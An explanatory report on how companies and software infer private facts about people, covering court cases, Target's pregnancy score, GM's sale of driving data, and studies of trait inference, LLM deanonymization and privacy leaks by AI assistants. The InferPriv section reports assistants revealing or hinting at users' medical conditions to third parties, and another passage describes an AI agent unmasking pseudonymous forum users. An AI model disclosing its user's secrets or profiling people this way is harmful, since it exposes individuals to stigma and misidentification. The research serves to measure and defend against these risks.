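In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, that most of the class had no right to sue for damages in a federal court. The US Constitution allows federal courts to hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and a company's breach of a statute does not necessarily cause one. Over a seven-month period, TransUnion had sent potential lenders credit reports containing a false alert about 1,853 class members. The court held that this was a concrete injury because it resembled defamation, the old legal wrong of telling others something false and damaging about a person. The other 6,332 members had the same false alert in their files, but the two sides agreed that no lender had received it in that period. Justice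 Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to someone whose enemy writes an insulting letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

The 6,332 people argued that a lender could have asked for their reports at any time. The court replied that this risk might justify an order to correct the files, if the danger was close enough, but not damages for harm that had not happened. Only Ramirez could sue over the letters, because there was no evidence that their defective format had harmed anyone else, or even that the others had opened them.

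Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the court's three liberal justices. He argued that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable care over his own file, and that violating such a right had traditionally been enough to sue. He also thought a letter linking someone to terrorists was plainly harmful. The majority feared that, without a requirement of real harm, Congress could let anybody sue over any breach of the law. That is a serious concern about some statutes, but it applies less well here, since every class member had a false alert in his own file.

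The ruling limits redress in two ways. First, a careful person who finds a dangerous error before losing a loan or a job over it may be unable to claim damages in federal court. Second, each member of a class must show injury, and the company often holds the evidence. At the appeals court's reduced rate, TransUnion would pay about $9 million to 1,853 people instead of $40 million to all 8,185, although it had been equally careless with all of them. State courts have their own rules on who can sue, so some people may still get redress there.

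Regulators do not face this obstacle. The Dutch authority could fine Uber without requiring each driver to prove his losses. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. Such early action can stop a practice before it does much damage, but people already harmed still have to bring their own claims.

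### Hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's recruitment platform and that every employer rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California, claiming that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

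Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. A recruiter probably didn't read his application at that hour, but the timing doesn't show what kind of software rejected him. It may have been a model that learned from an employer's past choices, as Mobley suspects, or a fixed rule set by the employer, such as a requirement for a particular licence. A fixed rule can also discriminate, but the employer would then bear more of the responsibility.

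Workday denies the claims, saying that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools do not make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the case to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleges, they had given it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. Otherwise, employers could escape discrimination law by giving that task to a supplier. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are.

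In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective claim on age discrimination, covering applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had scored, ranked or screened since September 2020 and who were denied an employment recommendation. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That figure counts applications, including those from younger people and people rejected for ordinary reasons, so it does not estimate the number of victims. In July 2025 Lin extended the claim to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a set of AI tools Workday had bought.

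None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software disadvantages older people. Mobley's own rejections cannot settle the question either, because a person can fail to get 100 jobs without discrimination, and a biased system can still reject somebody for a good reason. Experts would have to compare how similar applicants of different ages fared, using data from Workday and its customers. Even if the software ranks older applicants lower, Workday could argue that the rankings are based on reasonable factors other than age.

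The ICO, the UK regulator, audited companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more information than they needed, and some companies built large databases of potential candidates from job sites and social media without those people's knowledge. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The companies took part voluntarily, so the ICO may have missed the worst ones in the industry.

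Some of these tools also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking. One purpose was to check the software for bias, but the ICO found that the guesses were not accurate enough for that. The software could easily put someone who took a spouse's surname in the wrong ethnic group, and a supplier that relied on such guesses might miss discrimination. Candidates often did not know about these inferences, so they could not correct them.

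## Reported cases of inference from purchases, location and driving

In 2002 two marketers at Target, an American chain of discount stores, asked a new colleague, the statistician Andrew Pole, whether he could tell if a customer was pregnant, even if she did not want the company to know. Pole later built a score that estimated this from her shopping. The journalist Charles Duhigg described the project in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), a New York Times Magazine article. The case became the standard example of software inferring things about people that their own families don't know, although the most famous part of the story has the weakest evidence.

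Target's marketers wanted to know which customers were pregnant because people mostly shop out of habit, and those habits become easier to change around the birth of a child. American birth records are usually public, so new parents receive offers from many companies at once. Target hoped to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors knew about the baby.

### From a baby registry to a score

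To train a model, Pole needed customers whose pregnancies he already knew about. He found them in Target's baby-shower registry, where women had entered their due dates. Where it could, Target also gave each shopper a number that linked that shopper's card payments, coupons, emails and website visits. Pole could therefore see how the registered women's purchases changed as their due dates approached.

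Pole's team noticed that these women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and more calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements in the first 20 weeks. Suddenly buying scent-free soap, large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the birth was close. Plenty of people buy lotion, so no single product reveals much. Pole combined about 25 of them into a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimated the due date to within a small window, which let Target time its coupons. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

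The registry has a drawback as training data because the women on it had chosen to tell a shop about their pregnancies. A woman who is hiding hers may pay in cash or buy her vitamins elsewhere, so a score that worked well on registered customers could be less accurate for women like her, whom the marketers had asked about.

Pole described this work to Duhigg under his own name, until Target told him to stop. Two other parts of the article rest on people Duhigg does not name. An executive told him that Target tested its mailings on a small random sample from Pole's list and found that some women reacted badly. The company then began advertising lawn mowers next to nappies and wine glasses next to baby clothes, so that the products looked randomly chosen.

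The other unnamed source was an employee who reported taking part in a conversation with an angry father. About a year after Pole built the model, the father walked into a Target outside Minneapolis with coupons for cribs and baby clothes addressed to his daughter, who was still at school. He asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father said she was due in August.

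Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but would not say which. That makes its denial weak evidence against his account, especially as Pole had already described the project in public.

### What the sceptics dispute

Pole had done so in October 2010, at a conference run by the consultant Eric Siegel, who later introduced him to Duhigg. In a book extract reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, Siegel confirms that the project was real but calls its supposed link to the teenager unsubstantiated. Nobody has independently confirmed the conversation with the father. Even if it took place, a shop employee would probably not know why head office had sent particular coupons to a customer.

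The article in Machine Learning Times adds that the mailing should not have alarmed the father because Target disguised its baby offers. This is less convincing, because in Duhigg's account Target started mixing baby coupons with other offers only after some women had reacted badly. He does not date the change, so the girl's coupons may have been sent before it.

A better objection is that the same thing could have happened without any prediction. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), an essay reproduced in the AI Incident Database, notes that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers. If Target had mailed baby coupons to a million randomly chosen women and 2% were pregnant, 20,000 pregnant women would have received them, and it would not be surprising if one had an angry father.

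The essay also lists figures a reporter could have asked for, such as precision and the share of pregnant customers the score found. Target has published none of them. The essay defines two of the figures incorrectly. It defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged women who were not pregnant, but the term means the share of women who were not pregnant whom the score flagged, which can be far smaller. It also defines the false negative rate as the share of unflagged women who were pregnant, when it is the share of pregnant women the score missed. The only percentage Duhigg attaches to a prediction is an 87% chance that Jenny Ward, a fictional shopper in Atlanta, is pregnant. The AI Incident Database now places the teenager's family in Atlanta, so somebody may have merged the two stories.

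Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who spent years building similar systems for retailers, thinks the score must have produced many false positives. *Big Data* (Harford, 2014) reports Fung's alternative explanation for the wine glasses, that Target knew many of the women receiving the coupons were not pregnant. This explanation and the executive's can both be true.

An invented example shows why a retailer might not mind a score that is often wrong. Suppose 2% of a million female customers are pregnant, and a score flags half of them and 2% of the others. It flags 29,600 women, of whom 10,000, or 34%, are pregnant. Mailing coupons to these women would reach pregnant women about 17 times as often as mailing at random, and a wasted coupon costs very little. Target could have profited from Pole's score even if it was wrong about most of the women on his list.

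Some wrong guesses hurt people. In May 2014 the photo-printing company Shutterfly sent emails congratulating many people on a new baby when they had not had one. FlowingData (2014) quotes one recipient who had miscarried six months earlier and would have been due that month. Shutterfly blamed a random mistake, and there is no evidence that it had inferred anything about her. But a pregnancy score like Pole's could cause the same harm even after a correct inference, because a customer who then miscarries may not buy anything that would make the software stop sending coupons.

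Slate's *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014) concludes that people should worry less about eerily good algorithms and more about bad ones. This seems half right for Target. The evidence shows that a large retailer set out to discover pregnancies its customers had not disclosed and built a working list, but it doesn't show that the score was eerily good. Duhigg's claim that sales of baby products then "exploded" is harder to assess. He supports it with the growth in Target's total revenue from $44 billion in 2002 to $67 billion in 2010, which must have had many causes.

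### Driving records sold to insurers

Kashmir Hill, whose Forbes headline had made the Minneapolis father famous, reported a much better documented case in The New York Times in March 2024. Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt near Seattle, asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file after the price of his car insurance rose by 21%. He received 258 pages, which listed 640 trips that he or his wife had made in six months, with details of speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration. General Motors (GM), which made the car, had supplied the data.

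The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, investigated GM, which settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, GM ran two programs on cars fitted with OnStar, its navigation and emergency help system.

One GM program recorded a car's position, speed and heading, along with the time, every three seconds from when the driver switched on the ignition. GM's contracts called for coordinates to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres. Expanding the program from 500,000 cars to about nine million allowed GM to supply the British company Wejo and later Jacobs, an American consultancy. Both companies licensed the data to others for uses such as planning roads, choosing sites for shops and measuring the audience for outdoor advertising.

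The second program ran on the cars of people enrolled in Smart Driver, a feature that awarded badges for good driving. It recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and whether the driver wore a seat belt. GM sold these records, with the customer's name and address, to LexisNexis and another broker, Verisk. The brokers used the vehicle's identification number to link each event to a person and compiled reports that typically covered six months.

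The brokers or other companies then turned the events into a risk score. Texas sued GM in August 2024, alleging, according to Legal Dive, that outside companies calculated a "driving score" from factors GM had devised. Sharp turns, hard braking, driving late at night and travelling without a seat belt counted as bad. According to the filing, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Texas Accuses GM, OnStar of Violating Drivers’ Data Privacy* (2024), insurers used the scores and data to raise premiums, drop customers or refuse them cover.

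Such a file may give the wrong impression of a driver even if every event in it is recorded correctly. A driver may brake hard because she was following too closely or because a child ran into the road. A nurse on night shifts drives late because of her job. Dahl's file also combined his driving with his wife's. The score could still be useful to an insurer if people with many such events make more claims on average. Neither the FTC nor the Texas filing establishes how well the scores predicted claims, or how many drivers paid more because of them.

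### How drivers enrolled and found out

Many drivers did not know that they had joined Smart Driver. They enrolled at the dealership, on a screen where they could only accept or decline Smart Driver together with alerts about things like tyre pressure. The summary on the next screen listed the alerts but left out Smart Driver, so a customer who kept the printout would not have seen it mentioned. GM had told dealers to present Smart Driver as a kind of maintenance notification.

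Customers who tried to decline OnStar altogether saw a warning that they would lose all its services, including automatic crash response. GM did not mention on any of the enrolment screens that it would sell the data to brokers.

According to the FTC, many people discovered their files only after an insurer sent them an adverse action notice, which US law requires when a company treats someone worse because of a consumer report. Some then found hundreds of entries about their driving. One told GM's customer service that the company was "making me pay more to my insurance company". A driver whose location data went to Wejo but whose premium stayed the same would not have received this notice.

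### The FTC order and the states

GM ended its agreements with LexisNexis and Verisk in March 2024, soon after the newspaper report, and closed Smart Driver that June. In January 2025 it agreed to settle with the FTC, saying its commitments went "above and beyond existing law" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The FTC finalised the order a year later by a 2–0 vote.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies such as LexisNexis. For 20 years, GM must also get clear consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as emergencies. It must let customers get a copy of their data, request its deletion and, where the car allows it, switch off location tracking. The order also covers data that software derives from the original records, so GM could not avoid the ban by selling its own score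 instead of a list of hard stops. But GM only has to ask past buyers to delete the data they already have.

Trade associations for insurers and data brokers objected to the five-year ban. The brokers' association argued that the ban would deprive drivers of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which include seeing their own files. The argument has some merit, because many drivers used those rights to find out that their data had been shared. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to an insurer through an app or a device in the car. Drivers who do so at least know who is collecting their data.

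The FTC order imposed no fine, but states have since reached monetary settlements with GM. California announced one for $12.75 million in May 2026, subject to court approval. In October, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data* (Richards, 2026). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* gives the number of drivers as nearly 10.3 million, which makes the payment about $21 per driver. The payment is roughly 11 times the $20 million that GM reportedly earned nationwide from selling data to the two brokers, though the $20 million excludes its location contracts with Wejo and Jacobs.

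### Visits to clinics and churches

GM's location data could be more revealing than its driving data. The FTC describes records precise enough to follow one customer's car around a hospital car park. A month of records from another car showed its owner's routine between home and work. Removing names offers limited protection. In a 2020 court filing quoted by the FTC, an industry association that includes GM cited research finding that four random points in time and space could identify a person with 95% accuracy.

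Other companies collect locations from phones, often through ordinary apps, and sort the owners into groups. A broker can draw a virtual boundary around a building, list the phones that appear inside it and sell the list with a label attached. Between 2022 and 2024, the FTC brought several cases against brokers over such data.

In January 2024 the FTC accused InMarket of sorting people into nearly 2,000 advertising groups, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". The same month it accused X-Mode of making lists for a medical research company of people in the Columbus, Ohio, area who had visited certain specialists' offices and then a pharmacy. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion, and Mobilewalla of building groups that included pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. All four companies settled.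 An earlier case, filed in 2022 against the broker Kochava, concerned data that buyers could use to trace people to abortion clinics, places of worship and shelters, so the FTC did not have to show that Kochava itself had labelled anybody.

A location record does not show why a person was in a place, just as HMRC's flight records did not show whether a parent had emigrated. A phone in a clinic may belong to a patient, a cleaner or a courier. Brokers can reduce such errors by counting only long or repeated visits, but the remaining labels are then more likely to be correct, and a correct label is more dangerous for a patient who has told nobody about her treatment. The FTC based its cases on the risk of stigma, discrimination or violence if such information reached the wrong people, but the cases do not show how often this had happened.

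FTC commissioners disagreed about whether drawing an inference can itself be unlawful. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in January 2025, supported other charges against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla but dissented from the claim that sorting people by sensitive traits broke the law. He argued that the FTC could object to companies taking or selling location data without consent, but that the law did not limit the conclusions they drew from data they held lawfully.

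His position has the advantage of a clear boundary, because regulators can check whether a company obtained consent much more easily than they can check what its analysts have inferred. But it would not protect people from a project like Target's if the retailer had obtained its sales records lawfully. A woman who lets a shop record that she bought lotion has not obviously agreed to let it work out that she is pregnant.

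### Why case-by-case review helps little

A human reviewer could have helped some of GM's customers. Before cancelling a policy, an insurer's employee could ask who had been driving or whether the customer worked nights. A cancellation is also a decision that somebody could reverse, and the customer learns from the adverse action notice that there is a decision to challenge.

Most of the other inferences give the person no decision to appeal. When Target sends a pregnant woman coupons for nappies, it has not refused her anything. A reviewer who checked her score against the facts would find it correct and leave it unchanged. The same is true of a patient whom a broker has correctly listed as visiting a heart specialist. Neither person is likely to complain, because they probably don't know that the score or the list exists. A Target executive said the company mixed the coupons with other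 offers so that customers would not realise it had made the inference.

Companies can also avoid making the inference, or the law can forbid them to use it. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians too. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s* (2026) reports that this did not raise their premiums, probably because state law prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates. The rule protected drivers who had never heard of Smart Driver and would not have known to ask for a review.

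California's ban on using driving data to set insurance prices did not protect drivers' privacy, since GM had still sold records of where they went. The state's settlement with GM separately requires the company to delete driving data it has kept, apart from limited internal uses, unless customers expressly consent. If hard braking does predict accidents, the ban also means that careful drivers in California lose a discount they might have earned and pay part of the cost of insuring bad drivers.

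## Experiments on what purchases and online behaviour reveal

Target never published the accuracy of its pregnancy score, but researchers who make similar predictions usually report how well their models perform. Many use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model scores a random person with a trait higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks everyone with the trait above everyone without it has an AUC of 1.

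A model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a model for detecting an illness has an AUC of 0.95, so it ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one 19 times out of 20. At one plausible threshold, it would flag 75% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. If one person in 100 is ill, then out of 100,000 people it flags 750 who are ill and 4,950 who are healthy, so 87% of its flags are wrong. The AUC doesn't account for how rare the illness is, because it always compares one ill person with one healthy person.

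### Personality from bank records

In May 2017 a British money-management app emailed its customers a personality survey. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire matched the answers of 2,193 customers with two million of their bank and card transactions. The company behind the app had automatically sorted the payments into 279 categories, such as furniture shops and insurance, and the researchers calculated the share of each person's spending in each category. They then trained a model on 90% of the participants, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone.

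The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. The correlation averaged 0.15 for the "Big Five", the broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, that psychologists most often measure, and was 0.33 for materialism. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model would correctly rank two random customers about 55% of the time on a trait with a correlation of 0.15, and about 61% of the time on materialism.

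The correlations were low partly because the survey had only two questions for each Big Five trait. Correcting for this measurement error raises them to 0.21 and 0.42. People also buy groceries and presents for others, so their spending doesn't always reflect their own tastes. Still, spending predicted the traits better than age and gender did, with an average correlation of 0.19 against 0.11. In *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues later studied 1,306 bank customers and also took into account how their spending varied over time. They too found it hard to infer an individual's traits.

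Predictions this weak reveal little about any one customer but may be accurate enough for advertising. Gladstone and colleagues warn that firms could use them to aim gambling adverts at people with little self-control. As with Target's coupons, wrong guesses would cost the advertiser little. If a lender used such predictions to refuse loans, its mistakes would matter much more to the customers. A human reviewer could hardly correct them, because no document proves a person's self-control as a payslip proves income.

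### Medicine purchases before a cancer diagnosis

Ovarian cancer can cause stomach pain and bloating, which women may treat with shop-bought medicines before they see a doctor. In *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis*, Brewer, Hirst and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in loyalty-card records from two British retailers. They compared 153 women who had the cancer with women of similar ages who did not.

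Women with cancer bought more painkillers and indigestion medicines than women without cancer, and the difference was clearest eight months before diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for household size and contraceptive pill use, the results were more mixed. Buying indigestion medicine was associated with 38% higher odds of cancer nine months before diagnosis. Painkiller purchases differed 19 months before diagnosis but not in the final year. For the two medicines together, the adjusted results showed no significant increase and a significant decrease 15 months before diagnosis.

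This is suggestive, but the comparison group contained only 77 different women, whom the researchers reused to give each patient two matches. They also tested many months and several combinations of medicines, so a few significant results could have arisen by chance.

The highest AUC for indigestion medicine was 0.65, at 13 months before diagnosis, and it applied only to women who had bought some during the two years. Suppose a retailer has scores with this AUC for a million women, one in 2,000 of whom has an undiagnosed ovarian cancer. If the scores follow bell curves, a cutoff that flags 5% of the healthy women would flag about 14% of those with cancer. The retailer would then flag about 70 women with cancer and 50,000 without, so roughly one flag in 700 would be right.

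The researchers hope to develop alerts that encourage women to see a doctor. Some false alarms are acceptable for that purpose, although 50,000 extra appointments would be a lot for 70 cancers. If an insurer used the same flags to raise premiums, almost all the women it penalised would be healthy.

No one has yet replicated the result at scale. *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)* (Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study of ten cancers, with 1,450 patients and 1,450 people without cancer. Recruitment runs until January 2028. The participants in both studies agreed to share their shopping records and told the researchers about their health. A retailer already has the records of millions of customers who never volunteered, but it would need to know some of their diagnoses to train a similar model.

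Sales of medicines are more useful for predicting illness in whole populations than in individuals. According to *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance*, a review of such research, rising sales of common remedies have predicted seasonal illnesses such as flu up to four weeks ahead. Adding sales data also improved weekly forecasts of deaths from respiratory disease in England. A forecaster doesn't need to know which customers have flu, and it matters little if some customers buy cough syrup for somebody else.

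### Four payments

Card records can also identify people after a company has removed their names. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only the shop, the day and the price.

Suppose a colleague knows that Ruth went to a certain bakery on Monday and a certain shoe shop on Thursday. If only one person in the data did both, the colleague has found Ruth's record and can read all her other payments. The researchers picked random payments from each person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same ones. The shop and day of four payments were enough to single out 90% of people. Adding the approximate prices made people easier to find.

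Making the data less precise gave people only limited protection. When the researchers reduced each payment to a 15-day period, a group of 350 neighbouring shops and a rough price, four payments were enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were enough to single out more than 80%. Women and people with high incomes were somewhat easier to single out.

These percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how often anybody identifies people this way. To identify Ruth, the colleague has to know that she is in the data and learn about several of her payments from another source. That would be harder for a stranger than for a colleague, a spouse or another company with its own records of her.

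Sánchez and colleagues disputed the conclusion that such data are so hard to protect. They showed that k-anonymity, a standard technique that makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of several others, worked on an artificial data set. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, replied that this data set was nothing like modern records, and that the technique fails on those. Enough blurring can make any record anonymous, so the disagreement is over whether the data would still be useful afterwards.

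### From Facebook Likes to language models

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse pages and posts, could predict private traits. Gladstone and colleagues compared their own results with other studies and found that Likes and status updates predicted the Big Five personality traits considerably better than bank records did. They suggest that people use Facebook to show others who they are, but pay for things like gas bills for other reasons. The comparison is only rough, because the studies differed in their participants and methods.

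Models of that kind need training examples from people whose traits the researchers already know, but a general-purpose language model can guess someone's traits from their posts without such examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine general-purpose models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each person, including location, income and sex. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, infers that he lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

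GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. It was right about sex in 98% of cases, location in 86% and income in 63%. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

GPT-4's 85.5% score measures how often it agreed with careful human readers. The researchers read the Reddit profiles themselves and wrote down whatever they could work out, without asking the users for the correct answers. They omitted facts they were unsure of, which left 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160, or about a quarter. The profiles also came from forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The score therefore does not mean that GPT-4 could discover 85.5% of the facts about a typical Reddit user.

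A more recent study, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), had better answers to check against. It tested several methods on 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex on their profiles, after removing comments in which they stated these facts. Simply asking a language model, as Staab and colleagues did, gave the right answer 92% of the time, even counting as failures the few users whose histories were too long for the model. This supports the earlier finding for age and sex, but not for harder facts such as income. Sex is also a fairly easy test, since a coin toss would be right half the time. All the methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

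Much simpler software can pick up some of the same signals. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that basic statistical models could often predict traits such as gender and country of origin from Reddit comments more accurately than a naive guess, though their success varied between forums. Such a model could still be wrong about many individuals, because a naive guess is a low standard to beat.

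### From a pseudonym to a name

Language models can also search for the person behind a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to name almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so investigating 10,000 accounts would cost at most $40,000.

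The researchers acknowledge that these users were probably easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. The agent did much worse with some other groups, such as academics and job seekers on Reddit, finding between 25% and 52% of them.

Everyone in the Hacker News test also had a real identity that the agent could find. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to people with a traceable presence on the web. If the agent finds 67% of those 100 and names the wrong person for 7% of all the accounts, as it did in the test, it will produce 67 right names and about 70 wrong ones. The researchers argue that a careful attacker would make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about those in their test, but even at the same rate, about half the names could be wrong. An employer looking for the author of an anonymous complaint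 might then punish somebody who had never used the forum.

The researchers also built a system that matches accounts between two large collections and names someone only when it is very confident. At 99% precision, it linked 45% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, while an older technique without language models linked 0.1%. At the same precision, it matched only 2.8% of users across Reddit's film forums, where people give away less about themselves than people who discuss their work.

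### Chat histories

People often tell chatbots things they would not post on a public forum. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their ChatGPT data through their GDPR rights and donated 825,000 interactions. Over time, they used the chatbot more for questions about health and mental health, and they disclosed more kinds of personal information.

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained a fairly small language model to place each person in one of three groups for each Big Five trait. Its accuracy reached 61% at best, according to the news site Euronews (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*). For comparison, random guessing among three equal groups would be right 33% of the time. The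 model was more accurate with longer histories and less accurate for conscientiousness. The researchers think the risk to any one person is small but see major risks at large scale, such as political propaganda adapted to readers' personalities.

Other evidence on personality is weaker still. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), language models used interviews with real people to guess their answers to individual personality questions. For whether someone was reserved, the best model's guesses had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual answers. For whether someone was outgoing, the best correlation was slightly below zero. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Cögendez and colleagues trained their model on users' test results, while the interview models had no such training. An answer to a single question is also harder to predict than an overall trait.

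Facts about someone's life seem easier to infer than personality. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had a language model play each person in a conversation with a chatbot. They told the model to chat casually and treat personal information as private. Another model read the conversation and tried to work out 21 facts, such as age, occupation and use of medication. It could recover 33–41% of each profile, or about seven to nine facts, and when it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

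That last result is unsurprising, since the conversations were about mental health. The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers found that the overall amount of disclosure resembled that in real counselling transcripts, but a language model playing a nurse may give more hints about nursing than a real nurse would. The study of ChatGPT users is better evidence about real people, although its participants had agreed to share their chats, and people with the most to hide may have refused.

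### Defences

Removing personal details from a text before anyone else sees it only partly protects the writer. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, dates, ages and similar details from the Reddit comments, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best when people had stated a fact openly. For the facts that human readers found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues were in things like local slang. The models also rarely refused to profile someone. In 2023, Google's refused about 11% of such requests, Anthropic's about 3%, and OpenAI's and Meta's none.

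Deleting a few revealing posts may work better than editing all of them. Khan and colleagues' method lists the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's history. That is 13 or 14 posts for somebody with 450 comments, about the average in their Reddit sample. Removing the listed posts reduced the method's success much more than removing the same number at random. But somebody may already have copied the posts, and the method could also help someone profile the user.

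An AI assistant can also reveal private information about its own user. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models invented personal records of users with conditions such as diabetes and asked them to do routine tasks such as booking a hotel. A model might ask the hotel for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes. A second language model then read the reply and tried to guess the user's condition. The researchers ran the test with and without an instruction to protect the user's privacy.

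| Model | Secret stated, no instruction | Secret inferable, no instruction | Secret stated, with instruction | Secret inferable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

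With the instruction, three of the models almost never stated the secret, but the second model could still often infer it from their replies. The researchers counted a leak if any of five replies gave the secret away, and the second model had three guesses for each reply, so the risk from a single email is lower than the percentages suggest. The researchers subtracted the guesses that would have been right by chance. They used only ten invented people, and a busy hotel clerk may infer less from a guest's breakfast than a language model does.

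Protecting users' privacy made little difference to whether their needs were met in this test. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the necessary requirements in 94.8% of cases with the instruction and 95.1% without it. An assistant can often get what its user needs while disclosing less, for example by asking whether the room has a fridge without explaining why the user needs one.

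## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

The example of Ruth's agency assumed a caseworker who clears 60% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. Experiments can measure such rates because researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong. They can also compare people who check those answers under different conditions. In one experiment, reviewers made the machine's answers slightly worse. In another, they caught more than nine in ten of its easier mistakes. How well reviewers do seems to depend largely on whether they have anything to check the answers against.

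### Reviewers who know only what the software knows

In 2019 Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published experiments in which lay people estimated how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial, and only some of them saw a risk score. Green, who later criticised policies that rely on human oversight, says such advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when and how to depart from it.

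In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Each read 20 short profiles of American high-school pupils and predicted each pupil's rank, on a scale of 100, in a national maths test. The participants received a recommendation from either a statistical model or an earlier participant. One group had to submit the recommendation as it was, and the other could change it first.

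The people who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions missed the true rank by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that could not change it. They changed 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to those with the largest errors. Yet they were more confident in their predictions than the other group.

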